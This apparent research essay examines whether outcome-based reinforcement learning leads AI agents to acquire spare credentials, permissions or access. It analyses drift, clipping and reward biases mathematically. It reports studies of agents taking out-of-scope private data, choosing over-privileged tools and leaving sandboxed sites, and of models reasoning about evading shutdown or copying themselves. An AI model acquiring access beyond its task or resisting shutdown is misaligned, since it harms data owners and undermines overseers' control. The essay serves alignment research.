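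Other studies count tool calls, which is easier but less informative. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), training on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown raised the average from less than one working tool call per attempt to about one, and accuracy also rose. The paper interprets this as a sign that training encourages calls when they help. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8 during training on mathematics problems. The final figure exceeds the paper's estimate of the most that correct answers should require, and the paper suggests that the outcome-only reward may be the cause. But as with the spare credential, a call that one answer didn't require may still raise the average success rate, for instance by catching an occasional mistake, so the count alone can't show whether D was positive, zero or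 negative.

Correlations between acquisition and success are even harder to interpret. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tests whether ten agents acquire private data outside the scope of their task. The rate ranged from about 7% for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4, and agents that completed more tasks also acquired more data (a rank correlation of 0.82). More capable agents may do more of everything. For every agent, the rate was also higher among completed tasks than among all tasks. Refusals would produce this pattern even if the extra data did not help, because an agent that refuses a task neither completes it nor acquires anything.

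An agent can also have more options without succeeding more often. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures how strongly an agent's actions influence the states it reaches later. On three of four simulated websites, agents with more influence also earned more reward. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no such relationship, possibly because the hard part there was reasoning about prices. One model kept leaving the simulated Reddit for the real one and other outside sites, which gave it a high influence score but poor results on its tasks.

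Song and colleagues also hid an administrator's username and password on a page of a simulated shop. GPT-4o found them and logged in in 137 of 182 attempts, and its measured influence jumped when it entered a valid password. The agent had to log in to do the task, so acquisition clearly helped here. The experiment doesn't measure how often access is worth having when the task can be done without it.

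In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive stages of its training. Another model judged whether the answers showed reasoning about things such as evading shutdown, hacking or making copies of itself. The rate was 25% after training on worked examples and 38% after training on preferences between answers. It reached 46% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 12% by the end. Only the later fall is well supported, because the early peak is within the margin of error of the 38% before it, and two judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at that point. So reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers does not have to make a model talk more about gaining power. But the study tested what the model wrote, not what it would do with a useful credential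 within reach.

None of these studies measures D for credentials, permissions, money or computing power while an agent is learning to do real work. Where acquisition is the only way to finish a task, D is large. For the optional extras that the cancellation argument is meant to cover, D could be slightly positive, zero or negative, though the evidence on surplus tools suggests that zero or negative is more likely.

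### Credit for being useful

A defender of the cancellation argument can accept all of this, because training is meant to reinforce acquisition that helps, just as being locked out once teaches an engineer to arrange a second way in.

The reply is correct, but it implies that outcome-based training will increase acquisition wherever acquisition helps even a little, unless something offsets the benefit. So an inspector who finds the credential unused in 97 out of 100 successes has no grounds to expect the habit of acquiring it to stay constant.

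The credit is correct only relative to the reward. The owner of the database might accept two more failures per hundred bugs to keep an agent from holding write access in every episode. The automated tests don't measure that preference, so training treats the two percentage points as pure gain. In that case the reward is wrong because it omits the owner's preference, and the remedy is to include it.

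Agents do seem to undervalue restraint. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tested agents in 544 scenarios. Each scenario offered three tools with modest permissions and three with broader ones, and any of the six was sufficient for the task. Six of eleven models used a broader tool in more than 30% of scenarios before they had tried all the modest ones. Temporary errors made this worse. GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool in only 5 scenarios, but moved to one in 13 scenarios after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two.

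The errors had nothing to do with permissions, so the agent didn't need broader ones. In ordinary work, though, an error often does mean that a tool can't do the job. An agent rewarded only for finishing could learn to switch after an error because switching usually helps. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the models learned the habit this way. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), telling agents how much privilege each tool carries reduced premature switching but often only delayed it, especially after a tool had failed. When Yang and colleagues instead trained models to prefer lower-privilege tools and switch only when necessary, the models used broader tools unnecessarily much less often and largely kept their general performance, so they could give up at least some of the extra access with little loss.

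## Drift from finite samples

The spare credential became more common because it helped, but a credential that makes no difference to success can also become more common by luck. If 1,000 episodes happen to contain 58 successes with a request instead of the expected 50, training makes requests more likely, just as it would if the requests had helped.

Geneticists call the equivalent process drift. A gene variant that neither helps nor harms can spread or vanish because each generation is a finite sample of the one before. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applies the idea to language models that learn from text written by earlier models. A word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M words with probability (1 − p)^M, so rare words disappear first even though nothing selects against them. If each model learns only from the previous model's output, a missing word never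 returns. The analogy is close, except that a credential request can return because its probability never reaches zero.

### A random walk

For a neutral request, the average push on the logit is zero, so the variance of the push is the average of its square. In the earlier example without a baseline, 50 successes with a request contribute 0.9² = 0.81 each, and 450 successes without one contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each. The sum is 45. Its square root, about 6.7, is the standard deviation of the total push, which measures how far from zero a typical run ends up. In symbols, if s is the success rate, p the request rate and α the step size, the variance of the logit's change over n episodes is

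α² · n · s · p(1 − p)

With a step size of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.67. A rise of one standard deviation takes the request rate from 10% to about 18%, and a fall of one takes it to about 5%. Roughly a third of runs would end outside this range.

The next thousand episodes start from the policy that the first thousand produced. If the rate is now 18%, requests still make no difference to success, so the average update is still zero and nothing returns the rate to 10%. The logit follows a random walk, and its variance grows with every update. Quadrupling the number of episodes doubles the standard deviation, so after 4,000 episodes the typical range is about 3% to 30%. These figures are based on noise that stays at its initial size, but the noise actually grows as the rate approaches 50% and shrinks as the rate approaches 0 or 100%.

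Drift is therefore slow when requests are rare. From a starting rate of 1%, a typical run of 1,000 episodes would end between about 0.8% and 1.2%. If an agent soon goes from almost never acquiring anything to doing so all the time, drift is probably not the cause.

### What reduces the drift

A baseline b replaces the factor s in the variance with s(1 − s) + (s − b)², which is smallest when b equals the success rate s. In the example, a baseline of 0.5 halves the variance and lowers the standard deviation of the total push from 6.7 to 4.7. A baseline helps much more when the agent usually succeeds. At a success rate of 90%, a baseline of 0.9 reduces the variance tenfold. Without a baseline, even an agent that always succeeds would drift, because each success reinforces whatever the agent happened to do. A baseline of 1 would eliminate that drift.

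Larger batches also help. If each update averages the pushes from 16 episodes, its standard deviation falls to a quarter. After 1,000 such updates with a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the request rate would typically be between 9% and 11%. This takes 16,000 episodes instead of 1,000, however. A smaller step size with more updates has the same effect at the same cost. If T is the step size times the number of updates, which measures how much the policy can learn, and E is the total number of episodes, the variance with the best baseline is

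T² · s(1 − s) · p(1 − p) / E

So for a given amount of learning, using ten times as many episodes reduces the variance tenfold.

A penalty for departing from the starting policy pulls the rate back once it has moved, which neither method does. The usual penalty is a weight w times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a yes-or-no choice, it adds an average push of −w · p(1 − p) times the logit's distance from its starting value. The logit's variance then stops growing at about α · s(1 − s) / (2w). With w = 0.1 and a step size α of 0.1, the typical range of the rate is 7% to 14%.

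The penalty also limits useful changes. With it, the request rate for the spare credential would start at 5% and settle near 6%. Developers who want the agent to learn a lot therefore have a reason to keep the penalty small or omit it.

### How long a real effect stays hidden

Suppose the request isn't neutral but changes the success rate by D. Over n episodes the average total push is n · p(1 − p) · D, while the standard deviation, with a good baseline, is the square root of n · s(1 − s) · p(1 − p). The first grows in proportion to n and the second only with its square root, so the real effect eventually dominates. The two are equal after

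n = s(1 − s) / (p(1 − p) · D²)

episodes. The table gives this number for a success rate of 50%.

| Request rate | D = 0.10 | D = 0.02 | D = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| 10% | 280 | 6,900 | 690,000 |
| 1% | 2,500 | 63,000 | 6,300,000 |

When signal and noise are equal, about one run in six has moved in the wrong direction. Reducing that to about one in 44 takes four times as many episodes. The step size doesn't appear in the formula because it multiplies signal and noise equally. A smaller step doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed to detect the effect, but it limits how far the policy moves before then.

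For the spare credential, at a request rate of 5%, the formula gives about 12,000 episodes, roughly as long as the average climb from 5% to 50% takes at a step size of 0.1. Luck would therefore affect whether a particular run learned the habit about as much as the benefit would. With a step size of 0.01, the climb would take about 124,000 episodes, and by then the signal would be roughly three times the noise. The second spare adds only 0.0006 to the success rate, so it would take about 13 million episodes to distinguish its effect from noise. In any shorter run, it would behave much like a neutral acquisition.

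The same applies to small penalties. A penalty of 0.01 per request would on average halve a 10% request rate in about 12,000 episodes at a step size of 0.1. The noise would still be larger than this average effect, and in a substantial minority of runs the agent would request more often than it did at the start.

Grading mistakes increase the number of episodes needed. Suppose the true success rate is 90% and the tests give the wrong verdict in a random 10% of episodes. The measured success rate falls to 82%, which makes the rewards more variable, and the measured effect of any action shrinks by a fifth. Together these changes multiply the number of episodes needed by about 2.6. Random mistakes don't favour acquisition on average, but they leave more time for drift.

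### Equally good answers in different styles

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares exact and sampled gradients in a setting close to this one, to find out why reinforcement learning makes models forget old skills less than training on worked examples does. In the paper's setup, several outputs can express the same answer in different styles, as "4" and "four" both answer 2 + 2. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. A plain bug fix and a bug fix with a useless credential request would count as two styles of the same answer.

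Liang and colleagues prove that if a policy starts with no preference among the styles of each answer, exact policy gradients do not create one. An exact gradient averages over every possible output instead of sampling some. All styles of an answer start with the same probability and earn the same reward, so they receive the same update. In contrast, if the policy is trained on worked examples from a teacher that prefers one style, it moves towards that style on average, even though the others are equally correct.

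Sampled REINFORCE breaks the tie. With six equally likely styles, a rewarded sample raises the chosen style by 5/6 of a step relative to the average of the six, and lowers each of the other five by 1/6 of a step. Each style is as likely to be chosen as any other, so the average change is zero. But a rewarded sample always leaves one style ahead. For M styles, the expected squared size of the change is

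η² · P · (1 − 1/M) · ‖x‖²

where η is the step size, P is the probability of a correct answer and ‖x‖ is the length of the vector that represents the prompt. Averaging K samples for the same prompt divides this variance by K but doesn't bring it to zero.

Later updates start from the tilted policy. Liang and colleagues point out that their zero average no longer applies there, because the average update follows the exact gradient for a policy that already has a preference. When the styles compete in a single softmax, that gradient can widen the gap between equally good options, as it did in Geodesic's example. When a request has its own logit, the average update to that logit is zero at every request rate, so the logit still drifts, but earlier drift doesn't bias later updates.

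Liang and colleagues also ran simulations with eight tasks in sequence, 25 prompts per task, and 12 possible outputs, six for each of two answers. They replaced the exact gradient with an average over K sampled outputs per prompt, for values of K from 1 to 1,024, and used 50 random seeds. As K increased, forgetting, the loss of accuracy on earlier tasks, moved towards its level under exact gradients. The same happened in a second set of runs that averaged each update over 10,000 prompts, where forgetting stayed low. Even with K = 1, each of those updates used 10,000 sampled outputs.

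The simulations support the claim that sampling causes the difference, since only the number of samples changed. They are less direct evidence about style, because a style preference shows up as forgetting only when it is strong enough to make the policy answer incorrectly. The policy was also a simple linear model that produced one token at a time. Liang and colleagues also tested corrupted rewards. In the 25-prompt runs, reversing the reward of each output independently led to more forgetting than reversing all outputs' rewards together, which treats the styles of an answer alike.

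Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, observed the preferences directly in a small test with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They trained the policy with GRPO and no KL penalty. Although all outputs started with equal probability, the policy ended up concentrated on one correct output, and which one depended on chance in the early samples. The reward did not favor this outcome, since any mixture of the three correct outputs earns full reward. If one of the three had included an unneeded credential request, about a third of runs would have produced an agent that nearly always made it.

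This is harder to observe in a language model, which has too many possible outputs to track. Lochab and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often improves a model's first attempt while reducing the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. A model that had settled on a few of its correct methods would show this pattern, but we can't tell from the pattern whether it settled on them by chance or because it already used them more often.

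### Committal behaviour

Researchers first studied this kind of lock-in as an obstacle to finding the best action. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call a policy's behaviour "committal" when it quickly becomes near-certain to repeat whichever actions it happened to sample. They tested a choice between two options that always gave rewards of 1 and 0. Subtracting a baseline of −1 turned these into 2 and 1, so choosing even the worse option made the policy more likely to choose it again. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the policy settled on the worse option in 5%, 14% or 22% of runs, with larger step sizes giving higher rates. If chance in sampling can outweigh a reward difference of 1, it can easily decide between options with equal rewards.

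These runs used the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales updates to speed up learning. Under the ordinary gradient, the update from repeating an action shrinks as the action becomes more common, because it is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the action's probability. The natural gradient removes this shrinkage. Chung and colleagues prove that with the ordinary gradient, the policy in this two-option problem eventually finds the better option, but in practice they still saw it stay near the worse one when the baseline was negative.

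The size of the noise doesn't fully explain the problem. Chung and colleagues compared pairs of baselines, one above and one below the value that minimises the variance, chosen so both produced equally noisy updates. In a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, some runs with the lower baseline settled on the option worth 0.7, while all the runs with the higher baseline reached the one worth 1. This is because a low baseline makes the policy more likely to repeat most of the actions it samples, while a high one makes it less likely to repeat what it just did. They saw a similar contrast with an agent that had to cross a grid of four rooms to reach the best of three goals. With a very low baseline, the agent got stuck on a route that reached no goal within the time limit.

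*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) makes the idea precise by defining a committal rate. If the policy samples the same action at every step and the total probability of all other actions falls like 1/t^κ after t steps, the committal rate is κ. The ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of 1. The natural gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate, because the probability falls exponentially.

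The threshold is a committal rate of 1. If the chance of trying something else at step t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of never doing so in n steps is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero. If the chance at each step is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the chance of never trying anything else stays above one half for every n. Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm with a committal rate above 1 for some inferior action isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy. With the natural gradient and positive rewards, every action has some chance of becoming the only one the policy chooses.

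A follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), describes a "vicious circle" in which a lucky run of samples changes the policy, and the changed policy produces more of the same samples. Using the policy's average reward as the baseline breaks the circle. When one action dominates, the average reward is close to that action's reward, so repeating it earns almost no further credit. The variance of the natural gradient is unbounded with or without this baseline, so the baseline must work by making the updates less aggressive.

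Escape can still take a very long time. In one simulation from the follow-up, the best action had a mean reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95, a difference similar to the spare credential's effect. The rewards were extremely noisy, and the policy initially chose the second-best action 88% of the time. It took about 8 million updates to escape.

Such results guarantee a high reward eventually, but they don't determine what happens to a neutral habit, because an agent can reach the highest possible reward with or without useless requests. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, which excludes the neutral case. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee of reaching the best policy to any learning rate.

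Under the ordinary gradient, the rate of a neutral request with its own logit would eventually leave any value it reached. But it would spend longer and longer stretches near 0 or 100%, where the updates are small. Training usually stops long before the eventual change matters, and the agent keeps whatever rate it has at that point.

### Whether drift favours acquisition

A defender of the cancellation argument can accept all of this and reply that drift should be as likely to make useless requests less common as more common. If so, drift gives no reason to expect outcome-based training to produce acquisitive agents in general.

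This is true of the logit and nearly true of the request rate. A rise of 0.67 in the logit adds about 8 percentage points to a rate of 10%, while an equal fall removes fewer than 5. In the example without a baseline, the average rate over many runs therefore rises slightly, to about 11.6% after 1,000 episodes. The increase shrinks as the drift shrinks, and for habits that start above 50% the average rate falls instead. The effect is too small to support a general prediction that agents will become acquisitive.

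The symmetry argument addresses whether training tends to make agents acquisitive, but a developer usually deploys one model from one run, and the owner of a production database needs to know what that model will do. If its request rate drifted to 18%, users get an agent with that rate, even if another run would have ended at 5%. The drift doesn't average out over many users either, because every copy of the model has the same weights.

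One run also contains many habits. Suppose an agent could make 100 kinds of useless acquisition, each with its own logit, a starting rate of 10% and the same drift as before. After 1,000 episodes, two or three of them would typically have reached 30% or more, and about as many would have fallen below 3%. Someone searching for worrying behaviour would find the ones that rose and could easily conclude that training had rewarded them.

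Running the training several times helps to avoid useless requests only if the developer counts them in each run and chooses a run with few. Mei and colleagues argue that committal updates make practical algorithms sensitive to random seeds, and they prove that choosing the best of several runs makes failure unlikely. Choosing by reward works there because failed runs earn less of it. But a run that drifted towards useless requests earns the same reward as one that drifted away from them, so choosing by reward leaves the request rate to chance.

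Several independent runs can also show whether drift explains the change. If requests are neutral and only noise moves their rate, each run has about an even chance of ending with a higher rate than it started with. Ten increases in ten runs would then happen about once in 1,024 times. A developer who saw that should look for a benefit the requests provide, or for something in the training algorithm that favours them.

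## Biases in practical algorithms and what random rewards reveal

Williams proved that REINFORCE follows the true gradient on average, but companies rarely train language models with plain REINFORCE. PPO and GRPO add adjustments that make training more efficient and stable, and some of these shift the average update away from the true gradient. If an adjustment favours credential requests, the request rate will tend to rise in each run, even though the requests don't contribute to success.

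### Clipping and reused samples

Generating attempts with a large model is expensive, so training often makes several updates from the same batch. After the first update the policy has changed, and the batch comes from an older version of it. PPO and GRPO correct for this by multiplying each token's advantage A by the ratio

r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

For a neutral request, reusing samples has little average effect by itself, because an attempt's advantage is still unrelated to whether it contained a request. But reuse moves r away from 1, and large ratios make training unstable, so both algorithms clip r. For each token they maximise the smaller of r · A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A, where ε is typically 0.2. With that value, the algorithm stops raising a token's probability after a good attempt once the token is 20% more likely than when the model wrote it, and stops lowering it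 after a bad attempt once the token is 20% less likely.

The upper limit restricts rare behaviour more than common behaviour. A token with a probability of 2% stops at 2.4%, while a token at 85% would have to reach 102% to hit the limit, so the limit never applies to it. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) says this makes the policy too deterministic, because unlikely tokens can't gain probability fast enough.

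The lower limit has the opposite effect because it protects rare behaviour from large decreases. Suppose an agent requests credentials in 10% of episodes and a coin flip decides the reward. After an episode with a request, repeated updates would raise the request's logit by 0.45 for a reward or lower it by 0.45 for a penalty, unless clipping stopped them exactly at the limit.

| Limits in force | Request rate after a reward | Request rate after a penalty | Average |
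|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 6.6% | 10.7% |
| Upper only | 12.0% | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| Lower only | 14.8% | 8.0% | 11.4% |
| Both | 12.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |

In episodes without a request, the pushes are only a ninth as large and reach neither limit. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the two limits also have opposite effects on a policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over its options.

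In practice the upper limit often seems to matter more. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with real rewards. With both limits at 20%, entropy fell steadily and the model did poorly on the test tasks. Raising only the upper limit to 28% made entropy rise and greatly improved the test results. Ordinary learning could have caused some of the fall in entropy, but the upper limit must have contributed, since raising it reversed the trend.

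### Scaling by group spread and by length

GRPO's baseline is the group's average reward. That average includes the attempt's own reward, which appears to break Williams's condition that the baseline must not depend on the action. The only effect is that the average update is multiplied by 1 − 1/G for a group of G attempts, which shrinks it by about 6% when G is 16.

The standard version of GRPO then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives more weight to tasks that the agent almost always or almost never solves. With pass-or-fail rewards, this division can't favour a neutral request, whether common or rare, because the group's rewards are unrelated to which attempts included the request and every advantage is divided by the same number.

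With graded rewards, GRPO with very small groups can favour an acquisition that usually helps a little but occasionally ruins the attempt, even if it doesn't raise the average reward. Suppose a plain attempt always scores 0.5, while an attempt with extra credentials scores 0.6 five times in six and 0 once in six. Both average 0.5. In a group of two, dividing by the spread turns the higher score into +1 and the lower into −1, however large the gap between them. The attempt with credentials scores higher in five out of six comparisons with a plain attempt, so training reinforces requesting the credentials. Larger groups weaken the effect because each attempt has less influence on the spread.

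Many versions also divide each attempt's update by the attempt's length, as in the formula in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A token in a 2,000-token attempt then gets half the weight of a token in a 1,000-token attempt. Suppose credentials leave the success rate at 50% but make the agent's failed attempts twice as long as its successful ones, perhaps because it explores the database. Each failure then lowers the probability of the request half as much as each success raises it, so the request becomes more common. If the credentials lengthened the successful attempts instead, the request would become rarer. This bias doesn't depend on how common the request was to begin with, and averaging over all the tokens in a group largely removes it.

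### Adaptive optimisers

Williams also assumed that every parameter has the same step size. Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant of it, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the steps therefore needn't average zero even when the gradient does.

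This could favour common behaviour. In the earlier example of 1,000 episodes without a baseline, the 50 successes with a request pushed the logit up and the 450 without one pushed it down. These balanced only because each upward push was nine times as large. In the extreme case, an optimiser that kept only the direction of each push would take 50 equal steps up and 450 down, so the request would become rarer.

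Adam behaves like this on its first step. Later, the running estimate changes slowly and acts more like a fixed divisor, so the distortion is much smaller. Averaging many episodes into each update also reduces the distortion, because the pushes cancel before Adam rescales them. A baseline of 0.5 would balance the directions in this example, because it would reverse half of the pushes in each group.

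A penalty for departing from the starting policy could limit all of these biases, but only if the code implements it correctly. In their runs, Mao and colleagues used a penalty term whose gradient didn't depend on the starting policy, so they don't claim that it pulled the model back toward that policy.

### Rewards from coin flips

These biases are hard to measure in ordinary training, where a habit may also spread because it helps. Random rewards remove that possibility, because if a coin flip decides whether each attempt gets 1 or 0, every action has an advantage of exactly zero. A neutral request also has zero advantage under an ordinary pass-or-fail reward. If the average update were the true gradient, random rewards would produce only the random walk described earlier.

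Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model. It initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised this by 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding answers by coin flip raised it by 21.4. Shao and colleagues argue that the gain from coin flips can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers happening to be correct, because GRPO's advantages average zero, and if most rewarded answers are correct, most penalised ones are too.

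Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in up to 95.6% of its answers. Writing code did not affect the training reward, so it was a neutral habit in the terms used here.

When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", its test accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The higher test score after training was thus at least partly a side effect of using Python, a habit that the training reward did not encourage.

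Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and many of them never wrote code. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, wrote code in 92% of its answers and was less accurate when it did. Training on correct answers made it write code less often. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports a similar contrast on logic puzzles, where correct rewards reduced the use of code and random rewards had no significant effect.

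### Is clipping the cause?

Shao and colleagues attribute the spread of code to clipping, which lets already common behaviour gain more probability than rare behaviour. They tested this by removing clipping in three ways, either switching it off or changing the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch. Code use and accuracy both rose with clipping, but neither rose reliably over 650 steps without it. The results without clipping varied widely between random seeds, and some runs improved a lot. In the first version of their paper, they called clipping a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of a February 2026 revision, they say more firmly that clipping "can amplify high-prior behaviors learned during pretraining".

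Wu and colleagues argue instead that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen's figure was 0% on a benchmark published after its release. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement.

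They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought the model up to the accuracy it already had without the chat template, the standard formatting around each question. Shao and colleagues' gains were also small on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems are newer than the models' training data.

Contamination helps explain why the score went up, but not why random rewards changed the model's behaviour, which is the question that matters for acquisition. Reciting a memorised solution is also an existing tendency. If random rewards made the model recite more often, they strengthened that tendency even though reciting did not cause the rewards.

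Chen, Li and colleagues dispute the role of clipping in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They trained the same Qwen model with the same settings and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping sometimes got worse. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes.

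The calculation compares the typical sizes of the two parts rather than their averages, so it can't rule out a small bias that builds up over many updates. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages zero, so its total typically grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A correction a seventeenth as large that always pointed the same way would catch up after about 290 updates, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps. The true correction may be far smaller than this bound, and it may not always point the same way.

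Chen and colleagues agree that clipping concentrates the policy. With random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. They show mathematically that, without clipping, whether entropy rises or falls on average depends on the starting policy. For a choice between two options, it falls on average if each option's probability starts between 17.6% and 82.4%, and rises if the starting probabilities are more lopsided. They disagree with Shao and colleagues about whether this concentration improves accuracy, because they found improvements both when entropy fell and when it rose.

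Their own explanation is that random rewards harm strong models less. If 14 of a model's 16 answers to a question are correct, coin-flip rewards take an average of 1.75 units of credit away from the correct answers, compared with 4 units if 8 are correct. In line with this, a strong Llama model, distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, improved under random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no similar gain. But whether 14 or 8 answers are correct, the average loss equals all the credit that the correct answers would have received under accurate rewards. The average push towards correct answers is therefore zero for strong and weak models alike, so the explanation shows why strong models might suffer less but not why they would improve.

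*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, treats the question as open, because these studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### Updates that average zero but still change behaviour

Mao and colleagues show that large changes don't require clipping at all. They consider a group of G responses with coin-flip rewards. The update is

ĝ = (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · Sᵢ

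where Aᵢ is the scaled advantage of response i and Sᵢ is the gradient of its log-probability. Suppose four responses get rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, which become advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The opposite flips, 0, 1, 0 and 1, are equally likely and would produce exactly the opposite update. Every possible update has such a mirror image, so the average is zero.

The covariance, which describes how far the updates scatter in each direction, isn't zero:

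Cov(ĝ) = (a/G) · F, where a = 1 − 2^(1−G)

F, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of Sᵢ Sᵢᵀ. It is large in directions where small parameter changes greatly change the probabilities of the model's responses. It depends on the model and the prompt but not on the reward, so even rewards that are pure noise move different models in different ways.

This scatter can change average behaviour. Let f be any smooth measure of behaviour, such as the rate of credential requests. After one update with step size η, its average change is approximately

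(η²/2) · tr(∇²f · C)

where C is the covariance, ∇²f measures how f curves as the parameters change, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. If f curves upwards, a step in one direction raises it more than an equal step in the opposite direction lowers it. The average update to the parameters is zero, but the average change in behaviour isn't.

For a request with its own logit, the formula becomes

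(η²/2) · (a/G) · p²(1 − p)²(1 − 2p)

This is the effect described earlier, in which drift slightly raises the average rate of rare requests and lowers that of common ones. In a real network, where many parameters affect each habit, the effect can be in either direction. Mao and colleagues present the formula as intuition for their experiments rather than a prediction, because the accuracy they measure doesn't change smoothly with the parameters.

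### What happened in 32 runs

For their main comparison, Mao and colleagues took a late training checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The checkpoint solved 20.5% of 200 arithmetic word problems. They trained it for 500 updates on coin-flip rewards, using one of three kinds of prompt, and then tested it on the same problems. The first kind kept the instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning but replaced the question with random tokens. The second was made up entirely of random tokens, and the third used real arithmetic questions.

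| Training prompt | Average final accuracy | Best run | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Random tokens with the maths instruction | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Random tokens only | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

With the maths instruction, the model got slightly worse on average, although its best runs improved strikingly. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every test during training. Accuracy clearly changed more with the instruction, moving up or down by an average of 12.6 points, compared with 1.1 points without it. The change was larger with the instruction in all 32 matched pairs of runs. Four runs with the instruction and none without it made large gains, but that difference could easily be chance. The instruction may not account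 for the whole contrast, because the two sets of random tokens also differed slightly. Only the second set excluded digits and words such as "solve".

Accuracy rose on average from some starting points. At an earlier checkpoint, eight runs on real questions gained an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of them ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from this stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain. All 15 runs that ended at 50% or above fell below 50% when scoring required the answer format requested in the prompt. The runs changed how the model presented its answers, and perhaps also how well it could do arithmetic.

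Some large gains came without any clipping. In an earlier set of runs, every token's ratio stayed in the range where clipping has no effect, yet 5 of 15 runs with groups of four gained more than ten points. None of the 15 runs with groups of eight did. The theorem predicts about 1.8 times as much variance with groups of four as with groups of eight, but a larger exploratory search found almost no difference between the two sizes.

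Mao and colleagues also trained two checkpoints on the same responses and coin-flip rewards, without clipping. One came from the end of OLMo-2's general pretraining, and the other from shortly afterwards, when the training data included more mathematics. The later checkpoint reached 80% in its best run when trained on the earlier checkpoint's responses, while the earlier one never finished above 14% on either set of responses. On average, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points from one set and 13.7 from the other. These results depend on the scoring method, since the earlier checkpoint often answered correctly and then invented another question, but the same random rewards still affected the two checkpoints differently.

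Training on random rewards can also undo what a model has learned. In one test, the first 50 updates used correct rewards and the remaining 450 used coin flips. Two of the five runs had reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100 but ended at 1% and 3%.

The wide spread between runs makes the dispute over clipping hard to settle. If one run in eight gains a lot by luck, as in the condition with the maths instruction, a set of six runs will more likely than not include such a gain. A few successful runs without clipping therefore don't show that removing it helps. Shao and colleagues' result with clipping is harder to attribute to luck. They varied the probability of a reward from 0.1% to 70%, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points at all four settings. Noise can produce large changes without clipping, but this consistency suggests that Qwen's gains also had a systematic cause.

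### From writing code to requesting credentials

None of these experiments measured acquisition. The models answered questions in a single response and had no credentials to request or budget to enlarge. The closest parallel is Qwen's habit of writing code, which became much more common even though the reward never depended on it. This is evidence against the claim that practical training leaves neutral habits unchanged on average. The evidence is strongest for one family of models, and the mechanism is still disputed.

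If clipping is the mechanism, its effect on acquisition depends on which behaviour is already more common. Qwen wrote code in 65% of its answers before training. If an agent requests credentials in only 10% of episodes, an upper limit on increases would tend to make its requests rarer still. The same bias could raise a request rate of 65% to 95%. The rate in each kind of situation matters more than the overall rate, since an agent might seldom ask for access in general but nearly always ask after an error message.

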